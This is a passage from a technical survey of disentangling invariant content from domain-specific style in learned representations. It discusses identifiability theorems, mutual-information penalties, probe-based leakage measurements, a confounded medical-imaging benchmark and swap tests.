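| twice the distance from c to ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last encoder also has a loss of 0, although it gives c = 0.3 and c = 0.7 the same output. The theorem excludes it because it is not smooth at c = ½, where it has a kink. But a network with the common ReLU units can compute it exactly, and a smooth network can approximate it arbitrarily closely. A loss near the minimum therefore does not guarantee that z_c has kept all the content.

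With very many candidates, InfoNCE behaves like this loss, because the critic has to match the true partners and tell them apart from everything else. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to two kinds of data that arise in different ways, such as pictures and captions. Each kind has its own encoder and may have factors the other lacks. *Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to any number of kinds of data.

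### When the assumptions about pairs fail

| Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| The image determines its content and style | An acoustic shadow hides part of the femur |
| Content is identical in both views | The fetus moves between two scans |
| Every style factor can change within a pair | Both views come from the same scanner |
| All factors are continuous | The content includes a disease category |
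| The number of content factors is known | Almost any set of real images |
| Training reaches the exact minimum on unlimited data | Any real training run |

The third assumption matters most for removing domain information. Content here means whatever never changes within a pair. Two altered copies of one X-ray come from the same scanner, so the scanner's marks count as content unless the alterations change them. If the marks do count as content, the theorem guarantees that z_c includes them.

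Alterations can also have unexpected effects. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders on rendered images of seven kinds of object. When the two views differed only by small random crops, a classifier using z_c recognised 14% of the objects, no better than guessing. It recognised 42% with colour distortion alone and 100% with both. It also reached 100% when the researchers changed the hues inside the rendering program instead of distorting the finished picture. They suggest that distortion adds colour variation that the renderer never produces, and that the encoder may store some constant feature of it instead of the object's class.

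The result also depends on the size of z_c. In their simulations, an encoder with too few outputs learned a mixture of some content factors, while one with too many used the spare outputs to encode style, because that raises the entropy.

Daunhawer and colleagues tested their version of the theorem on simulated data with known factors. A regression on z_c explained 95% to 100% of the variance in content. It explained none of the variance in style when all factors were independent, but 87% when content influenced style and 89% when the factors within each block were also correlated. The higher style figures are consistent with the theorem, because content alone predicts much of the style when it influences style. Finding style in z_c with a probe therefore does not prove that block-identification failed.

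In their test with rendered scenes and captions, each caption used one of five types of phrasing. The phrasing has no counterpart in the picture, so z_c should not contain it, but a classifier identified it from the text encoder's output with 48% to 80% accuracy. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this failure to phrasing being a discrete factor, which the theorem does not allow.

### Domains without pairs

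Many datasets, such as Meng and colleagues' ultrasound images, have no pairs. Training on them can compare only whole distributions, so it can match the wrong content.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single number x. In the source domain, x lies between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half of that range. In the target domain, x lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value gives both domains the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1. But the labels are now opposite, so a classifier that is always right on the source is always wrong on the target. Mapping the target values to 2 − x instead would align the distributions just as well and make the same classifier always right on both domains.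 Without target labels, we cannot tell from the data which alignment is correct.

Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, proved a guarantee for unpaired data under further assumptions. Their encoder must give different images different representations, z_c must have the same distribution in every domain, and z_c and z_d must be independent within each domain. Under their assumptions, z_c is then an invertible function of content, and z_d of style. Earlier results of this kind required every factor to be independent of the others and needed at least 2n + 1 domains for n style factors, so five style factors would need eleven hospitals. Shrestha and Fu require independence only between content and style as blocks, and two domains can be enough. Even this weaker independence fails if, for instance, a sonographer turns up the gain to see deep structures, because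 the brightness then depends on the anatomy.

Shrestha and Fu also showed how to separate the parts without knowing the number of factors. If both parts have spare coordinates, an encoder can meet the two conditions with a constant z_c and the whole image in z_d. Among the encoders that meet both conditions, they therefore look for the one whose z_d uses the fewest coordinates. Any content in z_d would take up extra coordinates, so this choice moves the content into z_c.

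The remaining assumption, domain variability, cannot hold as written for continuous styles. It is meant to ensure that styles differ enough between domains. Formally, for every region of content and style values that content alone does not define, at least two domains must give the region different probabilities. Suppose style is normally distributed around 0 on one scanner and around 3 on the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Style values between 0.5 and 2.5 then have a probability of 30% on both scanners, which violates the assumption. Adding more scanners does not help because, by a theorem of Lyapunov, any finite number of continuous distributions will give the same probability to some such region.

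Requiring the condition only for regions that a smooth encoder might produce does not solve the problem either, as a simple case shows. Let content be two independent standard normal numbers, plotted as a point in the plane, and let style be independent of them. Suppose z_d equals the style s, and z_c is the content point rotated by an angle of s. Rotating the point by any angle leaves its distribution unchanged, so z_c has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of z_d. The decoder can undo the rotation because it has s. Both of Shrestha and Fu's conditions hold, for any number of domains, yet z_c is not a function of content alone. Exchanging z_d between two images would change the anatomy along with the style.

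It is unclear how often training finds such solutions. Ordinary networks may tend to learn simpler ones, and a label prediction loss would penalise any rotation that makes the label hard to predict from z_c.

### Orthogonal effects instead of independence

*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) replaces statistical independence with a condition on how the factors change the image. A small change in content and a small change in style must alter the pixels in perpendicular directions, meaning that the pixel-by-pixel products of the two changes sum to zero. Content and style may then be correlated, as when lighting depends on the object. The correct split of correlated factors does not have the lowest possible I(z_c; z_d), the quantity that the mutual information penalty is meant to reduce.

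They still assume domain variability and use it to prove that z_c recovers the content. The perpendicular effects of z_c and z_d, and the requirement that every style factor change the image in its own way, ensure that z_d recovers the style. The perpendicularity condition also excludes the rotating solution above, because changing z_d in that solution also turns the content, so its effect on the image is not perpendicular to that of z_c.

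Ultrasound contrast illustrates when the condition holds. Let the image be k·u(c), where k is the contrast and u(c) is the brightness pattern that anatomy c produces. Changing k alters the image in the direction u, and changing c alters it in the direction u′, the derivative of u. These directions are perpendicular exactly when the sum of squared brightness values in u stays constant as c changes. The sum stays constant when a femur slides across the frame, but it grows when the femur lengthens, because lengthening adds bright pixels.

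Timilsina and colleagues prove that if the directions are only roughly perpendicular, z_c still recovers the content, but z_d may contain traces of it. These traces can be larger when the directions are further from a right angle and when content affects the image more strongly.

### Why the guarantee stops at the block

Block-identifiability does not say which coordinate of z_c means what. Suppose the content consists of two independent standard normal factors, femur length u and femur thickness v. One encoder outputs (u, v), and another outputs the same point rotated by 45 degrees:

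a = (u + v) / √2 and b = (u − v) / √2

Both encoders block-identify the content. They also have the same I(z_c; z_d), since invertible re-coding leaves mutual information unchanged. The penalty therefore doesn't favor either encoder during training, however large λ_I is.

The difference matters to anyone who interprets a single coordinate. A femur of average thickness that is two standard deviations longer than average has a = 1.41, and so does a femur of average length that is two standard deviations thicker than average. Each new coordinate contains half a bit of information about length and half a bit about thickness. Someone who labelled a as "length" because it rises with length would mistake an unusually thick femur of average length for a long one.

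Penalising the mutual information between a and b would not help either, since they are independent. If u and v were not normal, this rotation would usually make a and b dependent, but by Locatello and colleagues' theorem some other mixing would leave them independent.

An encoder can also warp the content, for example by rotating each point (u, v) by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre. This swirl is invertible and preserves the normal distribution, but a strong one would make a linear probe for length nearly useless. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations, the learned function warped the content much less. Linear regression recovered the content with an R² of 0.98, but a good linear fit does not rule out a rotation.

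More specific pairs of views can recover more than the block as a whole, at least for style. *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) gives each type of image alteration its own space. The colour space uses two views that share their colour settings but differ in rotation, and the rotation space uses views that share rotation but differ in colour. The content space uses views that differ in both. One entropy term covers all the spaces together and discourages extra copies of the content in the style spaces. Another covers the content space alone and keeps the content from being scattered among the others. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this method recovers content and each style component separately. It requires someone to know in advance which alteration corresponds to which property, and it does not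 separate femur length from thickness within the content.

### Confounding penalises the correct split

Shrestha and Fu assume that content has the same distribution in every domain, as do Timilsina and colleagues. Timilsina and colleagues let style depend on content, but the assumption about content still fails if one hospital sees more severe cases than another.

The penalty then pushes the model away from the correct separation. When y and d agree in 95% of cases, the labels share 0.71 bits of information, so the two parts must share at least that much even if they separate anatomy from scanner perfectly.

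If the penalty weight λ_I is large enough, erasing the label from z_c gives a lower total loss than the correct split. The correct split has a penalty of at least 0.495 nats. If z_c contains no information about y, the penalty can be zero, but the classification loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. With a weight of 1 on classification, the threshold for λ_I is therefore at most 0.693 / 0.495 ≈ 1.4.

Rebalancing removes this conflict by giving rare combinations more weight. In the example, each image with agreeing labels gets a weight of 0.25/0.475 = 0.53, and each image with disagreeing labels gets 0.25/0.025 = 10. The labels are then independent in the weighted data, so they no longer force the two parts to share information. However, weighted averages are noisier because a few images dominate them. The usual formula gives 10,000 images weighted this way an effective sample size of about 1,900. If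 the labels agreed in every case, no weights would help. Rebalancing also corrects only for recorded labels. If one scanner serves an older population, age may still be linked to the scanner after the diagnoses are balanced.

### Invariance when label frequencies differ

Even much milder differences in disease frequency limit the accuracy of an invariant classifier. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital have a disease and 30% at another. If z_c has the same distribution at both, a classifier that uses only z_c flags the same share of patients at both. If it makes no errors at the first hospital, it flags 10% of patients at each, so at least 20% of all patients at the second have the disease but are not flagged. More generally, the error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least the difference between the disease frequencies. With frequencies of 95% and 5%, as in the confounded example,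 they add up to at least 90%, so average accuracy across the two hospitals cannot exceed 55%.

Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates it for invariant features with no source error, where the target error must exceed half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions. For two equally common domains, this divergence equals I(y; d), the same quantity that sets the minimum penalty for the correct split. For the two hospitals, it is 0.047 bits, so the bound gives a minimum error of only 2.3%. The 20% minimum calculated directly is stricter.

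Zhao and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods should align the label distributions as well as the features. Rebalancing aligns the label distributions when target labels are available. Unsupervised adaptation has no target labels, so the target label frequencies must first be estimated.

### When shared information cannot be isolated

Pairs do not always allow a clean split either. The minimum necessary information criterion describes the ideal invariant part for two views, X₁ and X₂:

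I(z_c; X₁) = I(z_c; X₂) = I(X₁; X₂)

An encoder that meets the criterion computes z_c from X₁, keeping all the information X₁ contains about X₂ and nothing else. If both views contain exactly the same content and are otherwise independent, z_c = c meets the criterion, but for many other pairs of views no encoder can meet it.

The two labels that agree in 95% of cases are such a pair. Let X₁ be one label and X₂ the other. To keep all 0.71 shared bits, z_c must distinguish "yes" from "no" in X₁, because the two answers lead to different predictions for X₂. But then z_c contains the full 1 bit of X₁, which is 0.29 bits more than the labels share. Flipping z_c at random in 10% of cases reduces this excess to 0.12 bits, but z_c then keeps only 0.42 of the shared bits.

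*An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case from drug screening in which one view is a drug's molecular structure and the other is the appearance of treated cells. The structure determines how the drug works, but the cells' appearance shows only part of this, such as the mechanisms that kill cancer cells. Healthy cells differ in state, but the structure indicates only that the drug leaves them unharmed. Neither view contains a separate piece that exactly matches a piece of the other.

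Their method, DisentangledSSL, treats the compromise as a setting. It first learns the invariant part by maximising

I(z_c; X₂) − β I(z_c; X₁ | X₂)

The second term is the information that z_c has about its own view but not about the other. Any positive β meets the criterion if it is attainable. Otherwise, a larger β removes more of this excess information but also more of the shared information, and under a technical condition each β gives a different compromise. The method then learns z_d to complement the invariant part while sharing little information with it. Wang and colleagues prove that this second step is nearly optimal, with an error no larger than the shared information lost in the first step.

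The proofs apply to true mutual information, but the implementation replaces I(z_c; z_d) with an orthogonality penalty, which can miss nonlinear dependence. The benefit of compression was small. When identifying drugs from cell images, the system ranked the correct drug in its top ten for 13.1% of images with compression and 11.5% without it (β = 0). On a second dataset, of gene activity, the figures were 16.4% and 15.8%.

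An imperfect z_c also makes z_d worse. If the z_c computed from the first view, X₁, contains some information specific to X₁, forcing z_d to be independent of z_c removes that information from z_d. *IndiSeek learns information-guided disentangled representations* (Gui, Ma and Ma, 2025) therefore makes the first view's z_d independent of the z_c computed from the second view, which cannot contain information specific to the first. This requires paired data. The paper's simulation had only one view, made of six independent numbers, so it tested the method's losses but not the use of a second view. Gui and colleagues supplied a z_c that depended on the first two numbers. With CLUB as the penalty and a reconstruction loss, z_d depended only on the other four, as it should. The z_d learned by DisentangledSSL, which uses an orthogonality penalty, also depended on the first two.

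## Does domain information actually leave the invariant part?

Some training methods remove nearly all the domain information that a probe can find in z_c, and others leave most of it there. The clearest comparison is a 2026 benchmark by Müller and Berens. After ordinary training on chest X-rays, a probe could identify the patient's sex from the part meant for disease in 85% of test images. Training with a MINE penalty reduced this to 52%, which is close to guessing.

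### What a probe can show

If a probe can predict the domain from z_c on test images where domain and label are uncorrelated, this proves that domain information has leaked into z_c. A failed probe doesn't rule out leakage, because the probe may be too weak to detect it.

Fano's inequality converts a probe's accuracy into a minimum amount of information. Suppose that two domains are equally common and that the probe is wrong with probability e. The probe computes its guess from z_c, so the guess cannot contain more information about d than z_c does. Someone who knows the guess needs only one more fact to know d, namely whether the guess is wrong. The uncertainty that remains about d is therefore at most h(e), the binary entropy, and

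I(z_c; d) ≥ 1 − h(e) bits

If a classifier predicts the domain from z_c with 85% accuracy, z_c contains at least 1 − h(0.15) = 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 bits about the domain. At 52% accuracy, the minimum is 0.001 bits, so z_c could still contain much more domain information.

A classifier's accuracy gives an upper limit on I(z_c; d) only if no classifier of any kind could do better. In that case, the limit is 1 − 2e, because h(p) is always at least twice the smaller of p and 1 − p.

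| Probe accuracy | Minimum information (bits) | Maximum, if no better probe exists (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 67% | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 76% | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 85% | 0.39 | 0.70 |

The last column describes an ideal, since nobody can try every classifier. Even a perfect probe's accuracy would leave a wide range of possible values for the amount of domain information that remains.

A probe's confidence can narrow this range. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as H(d) − L, where L is here the probe's log loss on test data. This is the lower bound introduced earlier with gradient reversal. Suppose a probe identifies the scanner with certainty for 4% of images and gives the two scanners equal probability for the rest. Its accuracy is 52%, so Fano's inequality gives 0.001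 bits. Its log loss is 0.96 bits, so the usable information is 0.04 bits, about 35 times as much.

Kleinman and colleagues also point out that, unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. So a later layer may be able to use domain information that a simple probe on z_c missed.

They trained a small network to choose left or right by matching the main colour of a checkerboard to a coloured target. The network needed the colour to find the direction, but its last layer ended up with almost no usable information about colour, even though no loss penalised it. A low probe score is therefore evidence that a penalty worked only if the same network scores higher when trained without the penalty.

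As with critics, a classifier that took part in training is a poor test of the result. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the adversary identified a protected attribute of the writer with 49.0% accuracy after 50 rounds of adversarial training. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%. If the attribute was balanced, 56.0% accuracy corresponds to only 0.01 bits of information, but the adversary's score had suggested that none remained. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same problem in models that predict age. The adversary became less accurate during training, but a simple logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered a considerable amount of the attribute information.

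### A benchmark with 95% confounding

Müller and Berens compared penalties on three image datasets in which they controlled the confounding.

| Images | Label y | Domain d |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0–4 or 5–9 | thin or thick strokes |
| Chest X-rays | fluid around the lungs or not | patient's sex |
| Retinal scans | drusen (deposits under the retina) or not | image filter applied or not |

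y and d matched in 95% of the training images. The encoder reduced each image to four numbers, two for z_c and two for z_d. One linear classifier predicted y from z_c, and another predicted d from z_d. Each method was trained five times, with a different fifth of the data held out for validation each time. In the medical datasets, no patient appeared in both the training and the validation data.

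Each dataset had three test sets. The original test set was the one supplied with the data. In the balanced test set, y and d were uncorrelated. In the inverted test set, 95% of images had combinations of y and d that were rare in training, so a network that relied on the domain would usually be wrong.

Besides the penalties, Müller and Berens tested rebalancing, which shows the network images with rare combinations more often, and an adversarial classifier, which uses gradient reversal on a single representation with no z_d. Their probe gave each image the most common label among its 30 nearest neighbours within a part. The table shows the results for chest X-rays. AUROC measures how well the network ranks patients with the disease above those without it, and guessing gives 50. The probe accuracies come from the balanced test set, where guessing gives 50%.

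| Training method | AUROC, inverted test | Sex read from z_c | Disease read from z_c | Disease read from z_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 | 85% | 68% | 63% |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 67% | 76% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 64 | 69% | 74% | – |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 72 | 61% | 77% | – |
| Distance correlation | 49 | 76% | 71% | 56% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 85 | 54% | 80% | 54% |
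| MINE | 85 | 52% | 80% | 50% |
| MINE + rebalancing | 84 | 50% | 80% | 51% |
| MMD | 49 | 82% | 71% | 61% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 77 | 60% | 73% | 60% |

After ordinary training, sex was easier to predict than disease from z_c, the part meant for disease. Both MINE and distance correlation with rebalancing reversed this. They also made disease easier to predict from z_c, so their low leakage did not come from removing all the information in it. Differences between AUROCs of 84 and 85 mean little, because these scores varied by 3 to 5 points across the five runs.

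The benefit depended on how strong the confounding was. On the digits, no method helped much until y and d matched in more than 85% of training images. At 98%, the best methods raised AUROC on the inverted test by 25 to 30 points. On the chest X-rays, several methods helped even when y and d matched in only 70% to 85% of training images.

### Good accuracy with the domain still present

Rebalancing alone reached an AUROC of 84 on the inverted test, almost the same as MINE, but the probe could still predict sex from z_c with 67% accuracy. After adversarial training, the probe's accuracy was similar, at 69%, but the AUROC was 20 points lower. The inverted test measures whether the classifier relies on sex, not whether z_c contains information about it.

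Suppose z_c contains two numbers, one describing disease and the other describing sex. A linear classifier that gives the second number a weight of zero is unaffected by any change in the correlation between sex and disease. Rebalancing trains the classifier to ignore sex, but does not train the encoder to remove it from z_c.

The other datasets contain more extreme cases.

| Dataset and method | AUROC, inverted test | Domain read from z_c |
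|---|---|---|
| Digits, rebalancing | 97 | 84% |
| Digits, MMD + rebalancing | 97 | 98% |
| Digits, MINE | 98 | 48% |
| Retinal scans, rebalancing | 90 | 80% |
| Retinal scans, MMD + rebalancing | 93 | 96% |
| Retinal scans, MINE | 97 | 53% |

On the digits, networks with almost equal AUROC ranged from no readable domain information to nearly all of it.

High accuracy in a new domain is therefore weak evidence of separation. Rebalancing may be enough for a user who only needs predictions that stay accurate at another hospital. But anyone who labels z_c "disease" and inspects it, or passes it to another classifier, would still be using a part that also contains information about sex.

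### Why MINE could work under confounding

MINE's success without rebalancing seems to conflict with the 0.71-bit lower bound from the previous section. Because of that bound, the penalty counts against the correct split. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) proved a matching result in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*. They showed that if the labels are correlated and the parts are independent, at least one part lacks information about its label.

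However, the bound applies to the training data, while the probe results come from balanced data. In the correct split, the two parts depend on each other in the training data but are independent in the balanced data.

A z_c that was independent of sex on the training data would have leaked sex on the balanced test. If z_c depends on disease alone, and disease predicts sex in the training data, then z_c predicts sex there too. To be independent of sex and still carry information about disease, z_c must also encode sex with the opposite effect, so that the two effects cancel. On balanced images, where disease and sex are uncorrelated, they no longer cancel, and a probe could find sex in z_c. The low leakage on those images is a sign that MINE did not make the parts independent on the training images.

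A simplified calculation shows how much dependence must have remained. Suppose z_c gives a yes-or-no reading of disease that is right 80% of the time, and z_d gives a reading of sex that is right 90% of the time, as in the benchmark. Suppose also that errors are independent and equally common in every group. The two readings then agree in

(1 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8) / 2 = 71.6%

of training images, where each factor is twice the corresponding agreement rate minus 1. The parts share at least 0.14 bits, or 0.096 nats.

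This also suggests why a moderate penalty can favour the correct split. Compare three things that z_c might contain, while z_d keeps its reading of sex:

| z_c contains | Loss for predicting disease (nats) | I(z_c; z_d) (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| the reading of disease | 0.500 | 0.096 |
| a copy of the reading of sex | 0.405 | 0.693 |
| nothing | 0.693 | 0 |

Without a penalty, copying sex gives the lowest loss, since it predicts disease correctly in 86% of training images. With a weight of 1 on the disease loss, the reading of disease is the best of the three options when the penalty weight λ_I is between about 0.16 and 2.0. Above that range, leaving z_c empty is best.

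Real networks have many more options, and the range will differ between datasets. But the calculation shows how MINE could work despite the bound, and why we should not expect the same result at every weight. An estimate near zero on heavily confounded training data would be a reason for concern.

Rebalancing removes the upper end of the range, because the correct split then has no dependence to penalise. This may be why rebalancing raised the AUROC of distance correlation from 49 to 85 but did not help MINE. The weight of the distance correlation penalty may also have been poorly chosen for confounded data.

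To show the effect of enforcing complete independence during training, Funke and colleagues used linear regression to recover two quantities with a correlation of 0.8 from noisy measurements.

| Constraint | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| I(z₁; z₂) = 0 | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| independence given either quantity | 90.9% | 90.9% |

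Under the independence constraint, the estimate of the first quantity was 1.07 times its own measurement minus 0.46 times the other measurement, which is the cancelling described above.

They found a related pattern in photographs of faces, where sex and smiling were correlated in training. The network with the mutual information penalty appeared to do well when the correlation was reversed, but did poorly on images with the same correlation as the training data. An inverted test can therefore make an overcorrected network look better than it is. The benchmark by Müller and Berens has no test set that repeats the 95% match. But their balanced test is evidence against serious overcorrection on chest X-rays, since MINE's AUROC there was 88, the same as for rebalancing.

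The constraint in the last row of the table avoids the conflict. It requires z_c and z_d to be independent among images with the same label and among images from the same domain. In practice, Funke and colleagues shuffle the parts only between images that share a label, then train the encoder so that a discriminator cannot tell shuffled pairs from true ones. On the face photographs, an ordinary network misclassified 49% of the rare non-smiling men, and the conditional penalty reduced this to 25%. The method requires discrete labels and needs more computation as the number of label values grows.

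It also covers only correlations that the labels describe. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) proves that the conditional penalty also loses information when unlabelled subtypes are correlated. For example, a hospital might use one scanner mainly for severe cases. If the label records only whether the disease is present, severity and scanner remain correlated among patients who have it, and the penalty discourages representing both.

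### Training time and two-number parts

MINE was slow on the retinal scans too, taking 76 minutes to converge, compared with 5 for ordinary training. Distance correlation with rebalancing gave similar results in 10 minutes on the retinal scans and 3 minutes on the chest X-rays, where MINE took 52.

The benchmark's parts are also unusually small. Two numbers are enough to predict a yes-or-no diagnosis, and under distance correlation with rebalancing, the points in z_c fell almost on a line, so the network was using only one dimension. The resulting z_c is essentially a disease score. MINE kept sex out of that score, but a z_c that must describe anatomy in enough detail to rebuild an image has far more room for domain information.

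Small parts also make the measurements easier. With two numbers per part, a critic has little to search through, and an image's 30 nearest neighbours are similar to it. Both the critic and the probe can more easily miss information in 512 numbers. Müller and Berens list larger representations and several simultaneous confounders as future work.

### FAnchor and larger representations

Vo and colleagues tested larger parts in November 2026 with a method called FAnchor. Its domains are different kinds of data about the same thing, such as a picture and its caption. FAnchor trains small networks on the output of frozen pretrained networks to compute z_c and z_d for each kind of data.

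To learn z_c, FAnchor averages the invariant parts of the picture and the caption into an anchor. One term of the loss pulls each part towards its anchor, and another pushes the anchors of different items apart.

FAnchor learns z_d by reconstruction, with no mutual information penalty. One decoder rebuilds the pretrained network's output as well as it can from the anchor alone. A second decoder, which receives only z_d, adds a correction. Because the anchor already accounts for the common information, z_d mainly needs to supply the rest. The reconstruction loss cannot change z_c. When Vo and colleagues removed this restriction in one experiment with 16-number parts, a probe's accuracy at predicting a picture-only property from the picture's z_c rose from 32.4% to 80.8%.

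They compared FAnchor with several methods whose objectives come from mutual information:

- FactorCL, from *Factorized Contrastive Learning* (2023), raises InfoNCE lower bounds on the information it should keep and lowers NCE-CLUB upper bounds on the information it should discard. Wang and colleagues note that it does not penalise overlap between the learned parts.
- DisentangledSSL includes I(z_c; z_d) in its objective but uses an orthogonality penalty in training. JointOpt is a variant that learns both parts at the same time.
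- RePercENT extends this approach to more than two kinds of data by learning an invariant and a specific part for every pair. Rizou, Frossard and Thanou (2026), in *RePercENT*, also start from a mutual information penalty and replace it with one on the covariance between the parts.

FactorCL, DisentangledSSL and RePercENT use substitutes for the estimate of I(z_c; z_d) that MINE and CLUB train against. Their results are therefore better evidence about those substitutes than about mutual information penalties.

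The controlled test used Clevr-4, a set of computer-generated pictures in which shape, colour and texture each have ten possible values. Vo and colleagues wrote a caption for each picture naming all three, then removed the colour from the pictures, so that picture and caption shared shape and texture but only the caption contained colour. A linear probe should be able to predict texture from z_c, but should do no better than chance (10%) from the caption's z_d.

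With 64 numbers per part, the probe read texture from the caption's z_d with more than 90% accuracy for every competing method. For FAnchor, the figure was at most 46%. Fano's inequality for ten equally common values is

I ≥ log₂ 10 − h(e) − e log₂ 9

If a classifier predicts the texture with 90% accuracy, its input contains at least 2.5 of the 3.3 bits that specify the texture. At 46% accuracy, the input contains at least 0.6 bits. FAnchor leaked much less, but its domain-specific part contained some common information.

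The gap may be partly due to the choice of penalty weights. For DisentangledSSL and JointOpt, Vo and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.1 on the penalty that separates the parts, and used 0.001 for JointOpt on Clevr-4. A stronger penalty might have reduced the leakage, though it might also have removed other information.

Domain information also got into z_c. In a version where only the pictures showed shape, a probe read shape from the picture's z_c with 43.7% accuracy when each part had 64 numbers. Accuracy rose to 90.6% when InfoNCE between picture and caption replaced the anchor loss. In another version, where the pictures lacked colour and the captions lacked shape, colour was fully readable from the caption's z_c with every method once the parts had 16 or more numbers.

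FAnchor's proof of block-identifiability does not rule out this leakage, because it assumes continuous factors and a z_c of exactly the right size, and the tests had neither. Leakage into z_c generally grew with the size of the parts. It also grew with the weight on the term that pushes anchors apart, as one would expect if the network uses spare coordinates to make items look different.

Vo and colleagues tested real recordings from VGGSounder, a collection of video clips in which people marked each label as audible, visible or both. They trained probes on parts with 64 to 256 dimensions and found a trade-off. Across methods and settings, the domain-specific parts that best predicted the audible-only or visible-only labels also leaked more information about the common labels. RePercENT predicted the domain-specific labels best and leaked the most. FAnchor leaked less than the other methods,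 and at similar levels of leakage it predicted the audible-only labels slightly better than DisentangledSSL and JointOpt.

Wang and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off in simulated data with noise that made a clean separation impossible. With little compression, z_c predicted both common and domain-specific labels. More compression made z_c worse at predicting both kinds.

Some of the apparent leakage in the VGGSounder probes may be unavoidable. For example, one storm clip has the common label "raining" and the audible-only label "thunder". Thunder and rain often occur together, so a z_d that contained only the sound of thunder would still help a probe predict rain. Unlike with the balanced X-rays, we don't know what accuracy a perfect split would produce on these clips.

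## What changes when one part is swapped or edited?

A probe can find information in a part even if the decoder never uses it, so researchers learn what a part does by changing it and looking at the output. The most common method is the swap test, which exchanges one part between two inputs and checks whether only the property that part is meant to encode changes.

### The swap test step by step

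Take a femur image from a GE machine and an abdomen image from a Philips machine. The test has four steps:

1. Encode both images.
2. Exchange their domain-specific parts, so that the femur's z_c goes with the Philips z_d and the abdomen's z_c goes with the GE z_d.
3. Decode both new pairs into images.
4. Have a judge, either a person or a classifier, say what each new image shows and which machine it seems to come from.

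The first new image should show the same femur as a Philips machine would have recorded it. But the decoder may ignore one of the parts:

| What the decoder uses | Anatomy in the first new image | Style |
|---|---|---|
| z_c for anatomy, z_d for style | femur | Philips |
| only z_c | femur | GE |
| only z_d | abdomen | Philips |

The swap test needs to check both anatomy and style, because a decoder that ignores z_d would pass a check of anatomy alone, and one that ignores z_c would pass a check of style alone. The test can also miss leakage. If z_d contains a copy of the anatomy but the decoder always takes the anatomy from z_c, the swap looks perfect, even though a probe would find the anatomy in z_d.

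The classifier used to evaluate the results is another weak point, because it recognises only the properties in its training labels. A classifier trained on four standard views and two machines would not detect that the femur came out 10% shorter. Confounding can also cause errors. If nearly all the Philips training images showed abdomens, the classifier may label any abdomen as a Philips image.

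One control is to decode an image from its own two parts, which shows how much error comes from reconstruction alone. Another is to swap z_d between two images from the same machine, which should leave the anatomy unchanged. If the anatomy changes by more than the reconstruction error, z_d contains anatomical information that the decoder uses.

### Swaps as a training loss

*MI-SegNet* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) builds the swap into training. Its network outlines the carotid artery in ultrasound images. The training data were 2,107 images of one adult from one Siemens machine, so the researchers had to create the domains artificially. For each image they drew two spatial changes, a₁ and a₂, from cropping and flipping, and two style changes, d₁ and d₂, from blur, sharpness, noise, brightness and contrast. The network receives a₁d₁ and a₂d₂, exchanges their domain-specific parts, and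 has to produce a₁d₂ and a₂d₁. Because the correct versions of both exist, the outputs can be compared with them pixel by pixel during training.

Bi and colleagues added this cross-reconstruction because, with the MINE penalty alone, the encoder often kept z_d constant and stored everything in z_c. A constant z_d contains no information about which style the decoder should apply, so cross-reconstruction penalises it.

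The table shows Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and the correct outline and equal 1 for a perfect match.

| Network | Siemens (training machine) | Ultrasonix | Toshiba | Cephasonics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-SegNet | 0.928 | 0.821 | 0.725 | 0.744 |
| without mutual information | 0.928 | 0.768 | 0.627 | 0.620 |
| without cross-reconstruction | 0.921 | 0.790 | 0.662 | 0.599 |
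| U-Net, a standard network | 0.920 | 0.742 | 0.572 | 0.529 |

Both losses helped on all three unfamiliar machines, although these test sets covered only 15, 3 and 6 people.

All four versions come from the same original image, so they show the same artery. Cross-reconstruction therefore would not penalise a z_d that also described the artery's texture, as long as the cropping and flipping came out right. The mutual information penalty complements cross-reconstruction by discouraging this duplication.

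Cross-reconstruction also has fewer style differences to transfer than the design suggests, because each of the five style changes had only a 10% chance of occurring. If those chances are independent, 59% of draws contain no style change, and in 35% of pairs neither image has one. The swap transfers nothing in those pairs.

Training makes z_c invariant to five artificial style changes. The Dice scores show that this invariance carries over to real machines well enough to improve segmentation, but they do not measure whether the machine can still be identified from z_c.

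### Contrast in brain scans

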